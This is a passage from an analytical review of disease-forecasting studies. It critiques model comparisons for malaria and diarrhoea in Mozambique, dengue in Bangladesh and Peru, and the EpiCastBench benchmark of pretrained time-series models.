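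Yaari and colleagues also built two ensembles, one that took a plain average of the models and one that gave more weight to models with a better WIS in the preceding weeks. Such weights are commonly made proportional to one divided by the score. If the three models scored 20, 25 and 50, their weights would be 45%, 36% and 18%. If they then forecast 200, 230 and 260 cases, the weighted forecast would be 222, while the plain average would be 230. The weighted ensemble keeps all three models and shifts their weights gradually, whereas the Thai mosaic uses only the model that recently performed best.

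The weighted ensemble was the most accurate method overall, but only slightly better than the plain average. The table shows the ensemble's MAPE averaged over the 11 provinces, then for the provinces with the smallest and largest errors.

| Horizon | Malaria, average | Malaria, Zambezia | Malaria, Maputo province | Diarrhoea, average | Diarrhoea, Zambezia | Diarrhoea, Manica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
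| 2 weeks | 16% | 9% | 23% | 13% | 8% | 18% |
| 4 weeks | 19% | 10% | 27% | 15% | 9% | 21% |
| 8 weeks | 23% | 12% | 35% | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| 16 weeks | 28% | 14% | 45% | 21% | 11% | 31% |

The baseline's average error was 38% for malaria and 29% for diarrhoeal disease. It is the same at every horizon because the baseline uses no data from the current year. The models' large advantage at two weeks therefore comes partly from access to the latest counts. A naive forecast, which repeats the latest count, would have had the same access, but Yaari and colleagues did not test one. If cases are rising by 5% a week, a naive forecast underestimates the count by about 9% after two weeks and 54% after 16. It might have come close to the ensemble at two weeks, but probably not at 16.

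As in Thailand, the test used completed counts, so it did not allow for late reports. Colborn, Giorgi and colleagues (2018), in *Spatio-temporal modelling of weekly malaria incidence in children under 5*, found that reporting delays kept Mozambique's existing alert system from detecting outbreaks in time for an effective response.

### Why Zambezia was easier than Maputo

The same ensemble was more than twice as accurate in Zambezia as in Maputo province. Yaari and colleagues link this gap to the coefficient of variation, which is a series' standard deviation divided by its mean. Differences in this coefficient accounted for 60–65% of the variation in MAPE between provinces. The coefficient was lowest in Zambezia for both diseases, and high in Maputo province for malaria and in Manica for diarrhoeal disease.

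The coefficient is a crude guide because it treats a seasonal rise that repeats every year as variation, even though that rise is easy to forecast. Malaria rates were much lower in Maputo province and Maputo City than in the north and along the coast, and malaria was declining only in those two provinces. Manica had the lowest rate of diarrhoeal disease in the country, at 19 cases per 100,000 people a week. For both diseases, the largest relative errors were in a province with a low rate.

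A province with a low malaria rate can have a larger percentage error but a smaller error in cases. Malaria averaged 39 cases per 100,000 people a week in Maputo City and 820 in Inhambane. A 45% error at Maputo City's average rate is about 18 cases per 100,000, while a 14% error at Inhambane's is about 115. An official who distributes treatment courses would worry more about the error in Inhambane.

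A falling trend can also raise MAPE, because models trained on higher past counts tend to forecast too high and MAPE gives more weight to overestimates than underestimates. Yaari and colleagues checked their results with a symmetric version, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual count, and got similar results. The bias in MAPE therefore probably explains little of the gap between provinces.

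Accuracy also varied between years. The long-range malaria forecasts were very poor in Cabo Delgado, Maputo province and Maputo City in 2020, and in Manica, Niassa and Tete in 2021. Incidence in those places and years differed most from the pattern of earlier years. Yaari and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 restrictions and changes in reporting may have contributed.

The change was abrupt in separate figures for Tete. *Spatio-temporal patterns and persistence of malaria incidence in Tete Province, Mozambique* (Mussafo, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) used monthly reports from the same national system. The average district had 2,865 malaria cases a month in 2020 and 1,192 in 2021, a fall of 58%. The data had no empty district-months, so districts that stopped reporting cannot explain the fall. Mussafo and colleagues warn that it may still reflect changes in reporting or in access to care.

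### Did the best model change between provinces?

Yaari and colleagues summarise each model's scores as a distribution over the 11 provinces, which doesn't show whether the best single model differed between provinces. Three models can have the same average score because they perform almost equally well everywhere, or because each is much better than the others in a few provinces. The choice of model would matter much only in the second case.

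The weighted ensemble beat the plain average only slightly, which suggests that no model had a large and lasting lead that recent scores could identify. If one model had been far ahead in a province for months at a time, its recent scores would have raised its weight there, and the weighted ensemble should have done clearly better. This indirect evidence is weak, though, because weights based on recent scores respond only moderately to differences between models. In the example above, a model whose WIS was two and a half times as bad as the leader's still kept a weight of 18%.

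Forecast accuracy differed more clearly between provinces than between models. The weighted ensemble's error on two-week malaria forecasts ranged from 9% to 23% across provinces, while the three single models had similar average accuracy. Briët and colleagues found the same pattern in Sri Lanka.

The neural networks' large lead in Vietnam did not recur in Mozambique, where N-HiTS only matched exponential smoothing on short series, even though it was trained on all the provinces together. Yaari and colleagues expect deep learning to gain an advantage as more data accumulate. The networks in Vietnam had longer series and weather inputs and were compared with weaker conventional methods, and any of these differences could explain their lead.

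### What provincial totals hide

Mussafo and colleagues found that monthly malaria counts in individual districts of Tete Province ranged from 43 to 17,411 cases between 2016 and 2022. Chiuta, Macanga and Zumbu repeatedly had high rates, and Tete City had consistently low ones. The provincial series combines all 15 districts.

Suppose each of the 15 districts normally has 2,300 cases a month, close to the actual average, and one district's count doubles. The provincial total rises by only 6.7%, well within the ensemble's normal error. Colborn and colleagues describe such outbreaks in early 2017 in parts of several provinces, including the districts of Machaze in Manica, Massangena in Gaza, Chibabava in Sofala and Sanga in Niassa.

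Summing also makes forecasting easier, because random errors in different districts partly cancel. If 15 districts of equal size varied independently, the total would have a coefficient of variation about a quarter of each district's. Real districts share a rainy season, so less of the variation cancels, but a 16% error for a province still implies a larger error for a typical district in it. The three models might also rank differently at district level. Methods that react less to the latest count tend to do better on noisier series, and pooled models would have more than 150 series to train on instead of 11.

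Provincial forecasts are still useful for some decisions, such as how many treatment courses to send to a provincial store. They are less useful for malaria control, since Mozambique organises bed-net campaigns and indoor spraying by district.

### Why the models used no weather data

Malaria and diarrhoeal disease both depend on rainfall and temperature, but Yaari and colleagues left weather out so that the tool would need only data the surveillance system already supplies. They wanted to avoid forecasts that fail when outside data arrive late or not at all.

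DHIS2 (2025) describes an earlier malaria forecasting project in Mozambique, run under the health ministry, whose model originally used climate data. When the climate data feed stopped working, the model went on producing forecasts from past malaria cases alone. The problem was discovered only when a team from the University of Oslo reviewed the code.

Weather data may help most at longer horizons. Colborn and colleagues forecast malaria in children under five in 142 districts over 26 weeks, using a model with case data alone, one with weather alone and one with both. Case data alone gave the lowest RMSE in the first three weeks, the combined model in weeks four to seven, and weather alone from week eight. But the case-only model had no seasonal term, so part of the benefit of weather at longer horizons came from information about the time of year, which Holt-Winters already includes. The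 weather-only model's 95% ranges were also far too narrow and contained almost none of the observed rates.

As in Sri Lanka, weather adds much less when a model already includes the season. In *Spatio-temporal modelling and prediction of malaria incidence in Mozambique using climatic indicators*, Armando, Rocklöv and colleagues (2025) added rainfall, temperature, humidity and a satellite measure of vegetation to a model of monthly district cases that already had effects for season and place. The average logarithmic score, for which lower is better, improved from 7.1458 to 7.1415, so the model gave the actual counts a probability about 0.4% higher. They left out one month at a time and trained on all the others, including later ones, which tests filling gaps rather than forecasting. The gain in real forecasts could be larger or smaller.

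Their model also detected outbreaks better in some provinces than in others. In Maputo City, it gave a randomly chosen outbreak month a higher risk than a randomly chosen normal month 98.5% of the time. In Tete, it did so only 57.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Armando and colleagues attribute the Tete result largely to missing data.

Mozambique is now testing a malaria forecasting system that uses weather data and forecasts by district. According to DHIS2's *Mozambique*, a country profile updated in July 2026, the prototype forecasts two to three months ahead, and the team has loaded rainfall and temperature data for all 161 districts. In testing, it flagged three possible surges in two provinces four weeks in advance. The malaria programme does not yet use it for decisions. Some rural districts have missing data, the weather and case data are not aligned in time, and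 staff still have to start the forecasts by hand.

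## Bangladesh: dengue in 11 districts

Bangladesh had its worst dengue season on record in 2023. Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 fatal dengue outbreak in Bangladesh highlights a paradigm shift*, count 321,179 cases that year, against 244,246 in the previous 23 years combined. Fuad, Milki and Al Aziz (2026), in *Tactical vs. strategic*, tested ten forecasting models in 11 of the country's 64 districts, over a period that includes the outbreak. SARIMA was the most accurate one month ahead, and Prophet, a forecasting program that Facebook released in 2017, was the most accurate two to six months ahead. They advise officials to choose a method based on the decision it will support. The advice is sensible, but the scores behind it mostly measure errors in one district, Dhaka, and half of the models forecast almost no dengue during the outbreak.

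The monthly counts run from January 2017 to December 2023. The test covered the last 16 months, from September 2022, or 176 district-months. July to October 2023 had 65.2% of the cases in the test. Hasan and colleagues explain that the health ministry collects dengue reports from 77 hospitals in Dhaka city, but elsewhere mainly from district and medical college hospitals. Part of the gap in case counts between Dhaka and the other districts may therefore come from differences in reporting.

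### Prophet and the pooled models

All ten models worked on the logarithm of the count plus one. Fuad and colleagues fitted SARIMA to each district separately, with one ordinary and one seasonal difference. They call it SARIMAX, although it had no outside predictors. They also fitted Prophet district by district, in a version that amounts to a regression on the calendar:

$$y_t = g(t) + \sum_{m=1}^{11}\beta_m M_{m,t} + \varepsilon_t .$$

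Here $y_t$ is the log count and $g(t)$ is a trend line whose slope can change over time. The indicator $M_{m,t}$ equals 1 if month $t$ is calendar month $m$ and 0 otherwise, so each $\beta_m$ is a fixed effect for one month of the year. An effect of 1.1 multiplies the count predicted by the trend by about three. Prophet has no autoregressive term, so a jump in last month's count changes its forecast only by bending the trend when the analyst refits the model.

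Each of the other eight models was fitted to pooled data from the 11 districts. They were linear regression, support vector regression, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost), two LSTMs, one of them with attention, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural network that forecasts ranges.

Fuad and colleagues prepared lagged case counts as possible inputs but included none in the final predictors, which were weather, season, year, population density and the shares of two of the four dengue virus types (serotypes). The regression and tree models therefore used no data on a district's recent dengue cases, and could distinguish districts only by population density and weather. The weak results for trees are not evidence against trees trained on past counts, such as the LightGBM models that Yaari and colleagues used in Mozambique.

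Another problem was that the serotype shares were annual figures. Fuad and colleagues assigned them to every month of the year, so a forecast made in March 2023 could use the serotype mix for the whole of 2023. Even so, removing the shares lowered the attention LSTM's RMSE from 4,084 to 3,933, below Prophet's.

### Accuracy at one to six months

One month ahead, SARIMA had the lowest RMSE, 3,717 cases, and the lowest MAE, 953. Over the other five horizons its RMSE works out at about 6,900, by far the worst of the ten. The model's two differences explain much of this. In its simplest form, such a model multiplies the latest count by last year's growth over the same months. If a district had 100 cases last July, 400 last August and 2,000 this July, the forecast for this August is about 8,000. This overshoots badly when an outbreak starts earlier than the year before and so has less growth left.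 ReliefWeb's *Bangladesh* (2023) carries a WHO assessment from August 2023 that the season's sharp rise had come unusually early.

In a sensitivity analysis on the test data, Fuad and colleagues found that an ARIMA model without seasonal terms beat SARIMA at every horizon, including one month. Its overall RMSE was 4,178, against 6,501 for SARIMA. Because the comparison used the test data, it does not show that a forecaster would have picked the simpler model in 2022.

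Prophet had the lowest RMSE at forecast horizons of two to six months, between 3,953 and 4,004. Its RMSE over all horizons was 3,975. Linear regression and the attention LSTM came next at about 4,083, and the plain LSTM scored 4,099. The random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost, TFT and support vector regression all scored between 4,110 and 4,112.

The five models are very different, yet their RMSEs were within two cases of each other, so they were probably making nearly the same forecast, and it was probably close to zero. One month ahead, none of them reached its outbreak threshold (80 cases, or 124 for TFT) in any outbreak month. When thousands of cases occur, forecasting three cases instead of six makes no visible difference to the RMSE. Prophet had the lowest RMSE, but it was only 3.3% below that of support vector regression.

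TFT's ranges fail in the same way. In outbreak months, its 80% range was about two cases wide on average, and the actual count was always above it. In forecasts one month ahead, the count exceeded the top of the range by more than 2,400 cases on average.

Training on logarithms probably lowered the forecasts further. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two situations, one followed by 10 cases and the other by 1,000. Averaging the two logarithms and converting back to a count gives about 104, while the average of the two counts is 505. Without a correction, a model trained this way forecasts a typical month, which is far below the mean.

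### A MASE of 26.45

Prophet had the best overall MASE, 26.45. Fuad and colleagues divided the test MAE, over all districts and horizons, by the average month-to-month change in the training years, also pooled over all districts, so the score doesn't mean that Prophet did 26 times worse than a naive forecast.

Prophet's MAE was 1,241 cases, so the denominator of its MASE was about 47. That MASE divides errors made up to six months ahead in a record outbreak by the average one-month change in much quieter years, so any method would have had a high one. Between May and August 2023, the total for the 11 districts rose from 980 to 42,960 cases, or by at least 1,272 per district per month on average. A naive forecast would have had a MASE of 27 or more over those three months.

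Because all districts share one denominator, this MASE does not put small and large districts on the same footing.

The errors were still very large. Districts in the test averaged roughly 1,300 cases a month, and Prophet's forecasts were 1,240 cases too low on average. SARIMA's best MAE, 953 one month ahead, corresponds to a MASE of about 20.

The study has no naive baseline on the test months, but the published totals allow a rough estimate of the error from repeating last month's count. The 11 districts together reported 18,314 cases in October 2022 and 42,960 in August 2023. If cases peaked in those two months and fell to almost nothing after each peak, the monthly changes add up to about 122,500 cases, or an average error of about 700 per district-month. The error would be higher if districts peaked in different months or the total rose further in September 2023. Even with some allowance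 for that, repeating last month's count may well have beaten SARIMA, and therefore every other model in the study, at forecasting one month ahead.

### How Dhaka decides the pooled score

Dhaka had 65.1% of the cases in the test. Based on the district errors in the paper, it accounted for 95% of Prophet's total squared error and 97% of SARIMA's. The pooled RMSE therefore almost entirely measures accuracy in Dhaka, and a method could forecast poorly in the other ten districts and still keep its rank.

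Fuad and colleagues publish the RMSE for each district, with all six horizons combined. The table gives five of the ten models.

| District | SARIMA | Prophet | Linear regression | Plain LSTM | XGBoost | Best of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | 21,275 | 12,871 | 13,240 | 13,296 | 13,321 | Prophet |
| Chattogram | 2,346 | 1,692 | 1,708 | 1,717 | 1,725 | Prophet |
| Barishal | 2,063 | 1,515 | 1,516 | 1,495 | 1,531 | Plain LSTM |
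| Faridpur | 672 | 844 | 834 | 839 | 852 | SARIMA |
| Khulna | 722 | 803 | 797 | 780 | 813 | SARIMA |
| Rajshahi | 739 | 732 | 715 | 719 | 735 | Linear regression |
| Jessore | 455 | 569 | 567 | 570 | 580 | SARIMA |
| Cox's Bazar | 478 | 533 | 528 | 532 | 551 | SARIMA |
| Mymensingh | 567 | 495 | 493 | 477 | 507 | Plain LSTM |
| Bhola | 503 | 458 | 452 | 458 | 463 | Linear regression |
| Sylhet | 94 | 81 | 72 | 77 | 82 | Linear regression |

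SARIMA came last in the pooled ranking but first in four districts, more than any other model. Linear regression had a lower RMSE than Prophet in eight of the 11 districts but a higher pooled RMSE, because Prophet was better in Dhaka. SARIMA's pooled RMSE was 64% higher than Prophet's, but the gap shrinks to about 8% if each district counts equally.

The district results are also weak evidence for choosing a separate method for each district. Using Prophet everywhere would have given an RMSE about 9% higher, on average across districts, than using the best of the ten models in each district, chosen with hindsight. Most of that difference comes from the four districts where SARIMA was best, beating the next best model by 8% to 24%. In the other seven, the best model beat the runner-up by 1% to 7%. The published district errors don't show whether SARIMA's advantage came from short or long forecast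 horizons.

Dhaka accounts for a larger share of cases in this sample than in the whole country. According to Hasan and colleagues, Dhaka district had 113,233 cases in 2023, or 35% of the national total, and Chattogram came second with 14,200. Manikganj, with the fourth-highest count, was not among the 11 districts. Including all 64 districts would reduce Dhaka's share of the cases, but its errors would still dominate the total squared error. Dhaka had about eight times as many cases as Chattogram, so the same percentage error in both districts would add about 64 times as much squared error in Dhaka.

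A score on a logarithmic scale, like the one in the Thai study, would weight the districts more evenly. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) used a logarithmic scale to rescore seven models' COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations. The models' rankings on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their rankings on average scores changed considurably because large places and epidemic peaks no longer dominated the averages. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the original and logarithmic scales, since errors in large places matter more for public health.

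The scale also affects how heavily a score penalizes forecasts that are too high. Suppose 10,000 cases occur, SARIMA forecasts 30,000 and another model forecasts 5. On raw counts, the errors are 20,000 and 9,995 cases, so the model that forecast almost nothing has half the error. On the logarithmic scale, SARIMA does much better, with an error of 1.1 against 7.4. Fuad and colleagues trained on the logarithmic scale but scored on raw counts, which favoured models with low forecasts.

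### Outbreak alerts

SARIMA was the best of the ten models at warning of outbreaks one month ahead. Fuad and colleagues called a district-month an outbreak if its count reached the 90th percentile of the training counts. They calculated this threshold separately for each model, and it ranged from 80 to 197 cases. A model raised an alert when its forecast reached the threshold. The numbers of months in the table were calculated from the published rates.

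| Model | Threshold (cases) | Outbreak months caught | False alarms | Chance of ranking an outbreak month above a normal one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 197 | 70 of 85 | 9 | 95% |
| Prophet | 124 | 12 of 92 | 1 | 87% |
| Linear regression | 80 | 10 of 100 | 0 | 91% |
| Attention LSTM | 94 | 12 of 97 | 0 | 84% |
| Plain LSTM | 94 | 4 of 97 | 0 | 84% |
| XGBoost | 80 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 70% |

An alert is correct when the forecast and the actual count fall on the same side of a threshold, so a forecast of 30,000 cases in a month with 10,000 can produce a correct alert. This is why SARIMA could have the largest overall error in case counts and still give the best alerts. It also kept the highest detection rate at longer horizons, although the rate fell with lead time. But its errors in normal months were large, averaging 275 cases over the six horizons, compared with fewer than 30 for every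 other model.

The last column suggests that the forecasts from linear regression and Prophet contained some useful information that their alerts did not use. The forecasts tended to be higher in outbreak months but were far too low to reach the threshold. An alert level tuned on the validation months, perhaps 10 or 20 forecast cases, might have caught many more outbreaks. Part of that ranking skill is trivial, though, because each threshold was the same in all districts. A model gets credit for forecasting more dengue in Dhaka than in Sylhet, without predicting when either will have an outbreak. In the Vietnamese comparison, each province had its own threshold.

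At SARIMA's threshold, 85 of the 176 district-months counted as outbreaks. A ministry that raised an alert in every district every month would have caught all of them, and 48% of its alerts would have been right. This rule gets 0.65 on the F1 score, which balances the share of outbreaks caught against the share of alerts that are right. SARIMA got 0.85 and was the only model to beat the rule, while Prophet got 0.23. Unlike the study by Areed and colleagues in the Mekong Delta, the Bangladeshi study did not compare its alerts with a simple baseline, so it does not show whether SARIMA did better than an alert based on last month's count.

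### Outbreak and normal months

Fuad and colleagues also report average errors separately for outbreak and normal months, and linear regression had the lowest in both. Its MAE was 16 in normal months and 2,245 in outbreak months, against 25 and 2,378 for Prophet. Yet over all months, Prophet had the lower MAE, 1,241 against 1,267 for linear regression.

These results are compatible only because the two models' groups contain different months. A month with 100 cases is an outbreak month for linear regression, whose threshold is 80, but a normal month for Prophet, whose threshold is 124. Such months are the mildest outbreaks or the busiest normal months, so counting them as normal instead of outbreak months raises the average error in both groups, even when the forecasts are the same. The comparison therefore cannot show that linear regression was better in either kind of month. The paper's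 text ranks Prophet second in this comparison, but its table puts it eighth of ten on MAE in both groups.

### Few significant differences

Fuad and colleagues used the Diebold-Mariano test to compare Prophet with the two LSTMs, XGBoost and TFT. They first averaged each month's errors over the districts, which left at most 16 values per horizon. With squared errors, no difference was significant at any horizon. With absolute errors, Prophet was significantly better than all four models one month ahead (p = 0.018), but no difference was significant from two to six months.

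The significance tests did not include SARIMA or linear regression. Prophet's lead over the models that were included was significant at only one horizon, and SARIMA beat it there. Its lead from two to six months could be chance. Averaging over districts before testing avoids treating 11 correlated districts as independent evidence, but with raw counts the result depends mostly on Dhaka.

### Choosing by decision, on 16 months of evidence

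Fuad and colleagues recommend SARIMA for short-range alerts, Prophet for forecasting the number of cases and linear regression as a baseline. The case for SARIMA alerts is the strongest, because the gap between 70 of 85 outbreak months and 12 of 92 is too wide for the different thresholds to explain. The case for Prophet is weak, because a hospital that used its forecasts to order beds and intravenous fluids in August 2023 would have run out almost as fast as one that had planned for no dengue.

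The principle behind the advice is sounder than the particular choices. A district office deciding whether to start spraying can use a method that overestimates cases, as long as it correctly predicts whether they will rise or fall, while a national store allocating fluids needs accurate numbers. A ministry could use the same two methods in every district, one for alerts and one for quantities.

Sixteen months cover one complete dengue season and the end of another. That is enough to show that a model breaks down in an exceptional outbreak, as most of these did, but not which model is best in an ordinary year or whether SARIMA would win again in the same four districts. Fuad and colleagues list the dominance of the 2022 and 2023 epidemic as a limitation and call for validation elsewhere. By comparison, *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* (2025) evaluated forecasts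 one to three months ahead in more than 180 locations over at least two to three years.

The test could now be repeated on later seasons in Bangladesh. *Bangladesh records 114 deaths from dengue in November* (2026) reports more than 102,000 diagnosed cases in 2025 and 181,620 hospital admissions in 2026 by 30 November. Both years were large compared with the training data but well below the record outbreak of 2023, so they would show whether the results for SARIMA's alerts and Prophet's small lead still hold after that outbreak.

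## Forty outbreak datasets: pretrained models against machine learning

The five country comparisons covered one or two diseases each, and none included a pretrained model. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, against 13 other models on 40 outbreak datasets. The two pretrained models had the best average ranks at every horizon and did not differ significantly from each other. Their lead is partly due to weak competition, because the other networks ran at default settings and the benchmark had no ARIMA or exponential smoothing. In the few tests that compare pretrained models with ARIMA on disease counts, neither is clearly better.

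### Forecasting a series without fitting it

A pretrained model is a pooled model trained mostly on series unrelated to disease. The developers give the network the first part of a series, compare its forecast with the values that followed, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a very large number of series and then freeze the weights. To forecast a district, an analyst enters its past counts and the network calculates the next ones. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, calls this zero-shot forecasting because the analyst estimates no parameters from the new series.

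Suppose a district reports 10, 20 and 40 cases in successive months, and the same rise a year earlier was followed by 60 cases. A SARIMA model needs several years of data to estimate a coefficient for this yearly pattern. A pretrained network has already learned from many other series that such patterns tend to repeat, so it can forecast about 60 cases from the district's history alone.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how TimesFM-3 works. Google released this model in August 2026, after the benchmark appeared. The model first rescales the series and removes any strong trend. It then cuts the series into blocks of 32 time points and passes them through 20 layers that use attention to weigh the blocks against each other. For each future step it outputs nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, and the median serves as the single-number forecast. Eight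 years of monthly counts make three blocks, and two years make less than one.

TimesFM-3 has about 330 million weights. Google trained it on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and artificial series. Panja and colleagues describe Chronos-2 as pretrained on large artificial datasets.

### What the benchmark covers

Each dataset contains 4 to 107 regional series of 60 to 2,088 observations each. Twenty-one of the datasets cover COVID-19 and nine cover dengue. The rest cover influenza, Zika, chikungunya, tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox. None covers malaria, and none comes from Africa or from any of the five countries in the earlier comparisons.

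The short, medium and long horizons were 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data, 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data, and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data. The other 13 models were a naive baseline, two tree methods (random forest and XGBoost), a simple linear model and nine neural networks. The strongest of these networks was KAN, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of the single weight used in an ordinary network.

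Panja and colleagues call their test "fixed-origin" in one place and "rolling-window" in another. If each dataset had a single forecast origin, the short-horizon score for the 19 daily datasets is based on one week per dataset.

### How the rank test works

The Friedman test ranks the 15 models on each dataset from lowest error (1) to highest (15), then averages each model's ranks over the datasets. If all the models were equally good, every average would be close to 8. The test checks whether the averages are further apart than chance would explain, and they were at every horizon and on every error measure.

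A second test, called multiple comparisons with the best, compares each model's average rank with the best average rank. With 15 models and 40 datasets, a model must trail the best by about 3.4 ranks, by the usual formula, to be distinguishable from it. The table gives average ranks at the short horizon.

| Model | MASE | RMSE | MAE | Symmetric percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.04 | 2.80 | 2.54 | 4.12 |
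| TimesFM | 2.43 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 2.75 |
| KAN | 5.66 | 5.22 | 5.27 | 5.00 |
| Random forest | 6.04 | 8.07 | 8.39 | 4.88 |
| XGBoost | 6.28 | 8.44 | 8.17 | 5.38 |
| LSTM | 9.35 | 10.24 | 9.80 | 11.30 |
| Naive | 10.29 | 11.98 | 12.37 | 10.05 |

Chronos-2 and TimesFM are well within 3.4 ranks of each other on every measure. KAN is 3.6 ranks behind the leader on MASE, just over the 3.4 needed to separate them, but only 2.3 to 2.7 behind on the other three measures. Both tree methods are also within 3.4 ranks of the leader on the symmetric percentage error. The pretrained models' lead over the best machine-learning models at short horizons is therefore less secure than the MASE ranks suggest.

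Ranks also don't reflect the size of a win. In one Malaysian dengue dataset, Chronos-2 had an average error of 0.01 cases a week and KAN 0.11. That gap makes no practical difference to a health officer, but it counts as much in the ranking as a win by thousands of cases. The test also treats the 40 datasets as independent, although more than half of them cover the same pandemic.

### Datasets where other models won

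At the short horizon, a pretrained model had or tied for the lowest MASE in 33 of the 40 datasets. The table includes five of the seven exceptions.

| Dataset | Length | Zeros | Better tree method | KAN | Chronos-2 | TimesFM | Lowest MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, Colombia | 835 weeks | 0.5% | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.20 | Chronos-2 |
| Dengue, Brazil | 240 months | 6% | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.61 | 1.75 | XGBoost |
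| Dengue, Philippines | 204 months | 22% | 24.84 | 21.53 | 23.14 | 23.60 | KAN |
| Tuberculosis, Japan | 216 months | 0% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | N-HiTS, by 0.001 |
| Tuberculosis, China | 60 months | 0% | 1.36 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 1.02 | Chronos-2 |
| Chickenpox, Hungary | 522 weeks | 4% | 1.24 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.14 | TiDE, 0.91 |
| COVID-19, Chile | 97 days | 71% | 2.94 | 3.02 | 1.31 | 1.83 | DeepAR, 1.13 |
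| COVID-19, China | 320 days | 75% | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.30 | 0.28 | TimesFM |

TiDE and DeepAR, like N-HiTS, are neural networks that Panja and colleagues trained from scratch on each dataset.

A pretrained model won or tied on 31 of the 35 daily and weekly datasets but on only two of the five monthly ones. This difference matters to ministries because most of the country studies used monthly counts, but five datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

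Panja and colleagues found that the pretrained models were less consistently ahead in short series with many zeros. Chile is the clearest case. In Brazil's chikungunya data, with 72 months and 45% zeros, TimesFM had the lowest MASE, but TSMixer, another small network, had an average error of 21 cases, against 35 for TimesFM and 54 for Chronos-2. Many zeros alone did not remove the lead, since the pretrained models' errors were less than half those of the better tree method in China's COVID-19 data, which had even more zeros but three times as many observations as Chile's. The finding is based on very few datasets and was weaker at the long horizon, where Chronos-2 had the lowest MAE and RMSE in Chile.

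### Weak competitors and a doubtful baseline

Panja and colleagues left out vector autoregression, which models several series jointly, because long runs of zeros make its estimates unstable. They also left out ARIMA and exponential smoothing, although both can run on one series at a time. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a ministry that already uses SARIMA should switch.

Each model used 24 past observations as input, and the researchers left nearly all other settings at their defaults. For weekly data, that window is too short to include the same season of the previous year. The networks also seem to have received raw counts. In the Chinese tuberculosis data, which contain no zeros, DeepAR's symmetric percentage error was 199.9%, close to the 200% maximum that a model gets by forecasting almost no cases. Dividing each series by its own average, as analysts usually do, would probably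 have prevented this. Pretrained models such as TimesFM rescale their input automatically, which may explain part of their lead over the other networks.

The naive baseline is also doubtful. Panja and colleagues describe it as repeating the last observation, but its errors do not fit that description. In the Czech COVID-19 data, it missed by an average of 217 cases a day, while most of the other models missed by less than two. Models working from recent counts could hardly have forecast the following week so closely if the last count had been that far off. The baseline may have used the average of the whole pandemic. The benchmark's scores therefore do not show how much the leading models improve on repeating the latest count.

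At least one dataset seems to contain running totals instead of new cases. In the Indian COVID-19 data, DeepAR again forecast close to zero and its average error was 1.1 million cases per state per day, so the recorded figures must have averaged about 1.1 million. If these were new cases, the 31 states and territories would have had 34 million a day in total, which is impossible. A running total changes little from day to day and is easy to forecast, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can forecast outbreaks.

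Panja and colleagues averaged the scores over all the regions in each dataset, so, as in Mozambique, the published results do not show whether the best model differed between regions.

### Were the test data in the training data?

Most of the benchmark's data come from public sources, such as national COVID-19 dashboards and US influenza records, and developers of pretrained models collect public series in bulk. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of those datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

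Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *A comparative study of time series foundation models* that the training data for Moirai, a pretrained model from Salesforce, included COVID-19 series. Moirai was not in EpiCastBench. TimesFM-3's training data include search volumes up to the end of 2022. Searches about an illness often rise and fall with its cases, so a model can learn the shape of an epidemic without training on case counts.

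Panja and colleagues do not list overlap between training and test data among their limitations. If Chronos-2's training data were all artificial, as their description implies, its strong results cannot come from having trained on the test series. Overlap would then be unlikely to explain the pretrained models' whole lead, since Chronos-2 did about as well as TimesFM.

The cleanest check is to test a pretrained model on data from after its training period. Ebrahim and colleagues did this for TimesFM-3 on 101 macroeconomic series and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and the classical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing. The result may not carry over to outbreaks, but it suggests that pretrained models' leads on older public data could shrink on newer data.

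### Pretrained models against ARIMA

The test closest to a ministry's situation is from northern Peru. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* (Mills, Falconi-Agapito and colleagues, 2025) forecasts monthly dengue cases one month ahead in 14 provinces from 2018 to 2021. It compares TimeGPT, a model pretrained on more than 100 billion data points, with and without weather data, against SARIMA models refitted in each province every month, a naive forecast and several others. The WIS in the table is on a logarithmic scale.

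| Model | WIS | Observed counts inside the 95% range | First outbreak months of the year detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of six models | 0.34 | 95.2% | 82% |
| SARIMA | 0.36 | 93.5% | 64% |
| Naive | 0.38 | 97.3% | 91% |
| TimeGPT with weather | 0.41 | 88.1% | 91% |
| TimeGPT without weather | 0.42 | 85.6% | 73% |

Both versions of TimeGPT did worse than repeating the last count, partly because their forecast ranges were too narrow. TimeGPT with weather data was much better than SARIMA at detecting the first month of the year in which a province passed 50 cases per 100,000 people, but the percentages are consistent with only 11 such months, of which TimeGPT probably detected 10 and SARIMA 7. The naive forecast detected as many as TimeGPT but had far more false alarms.

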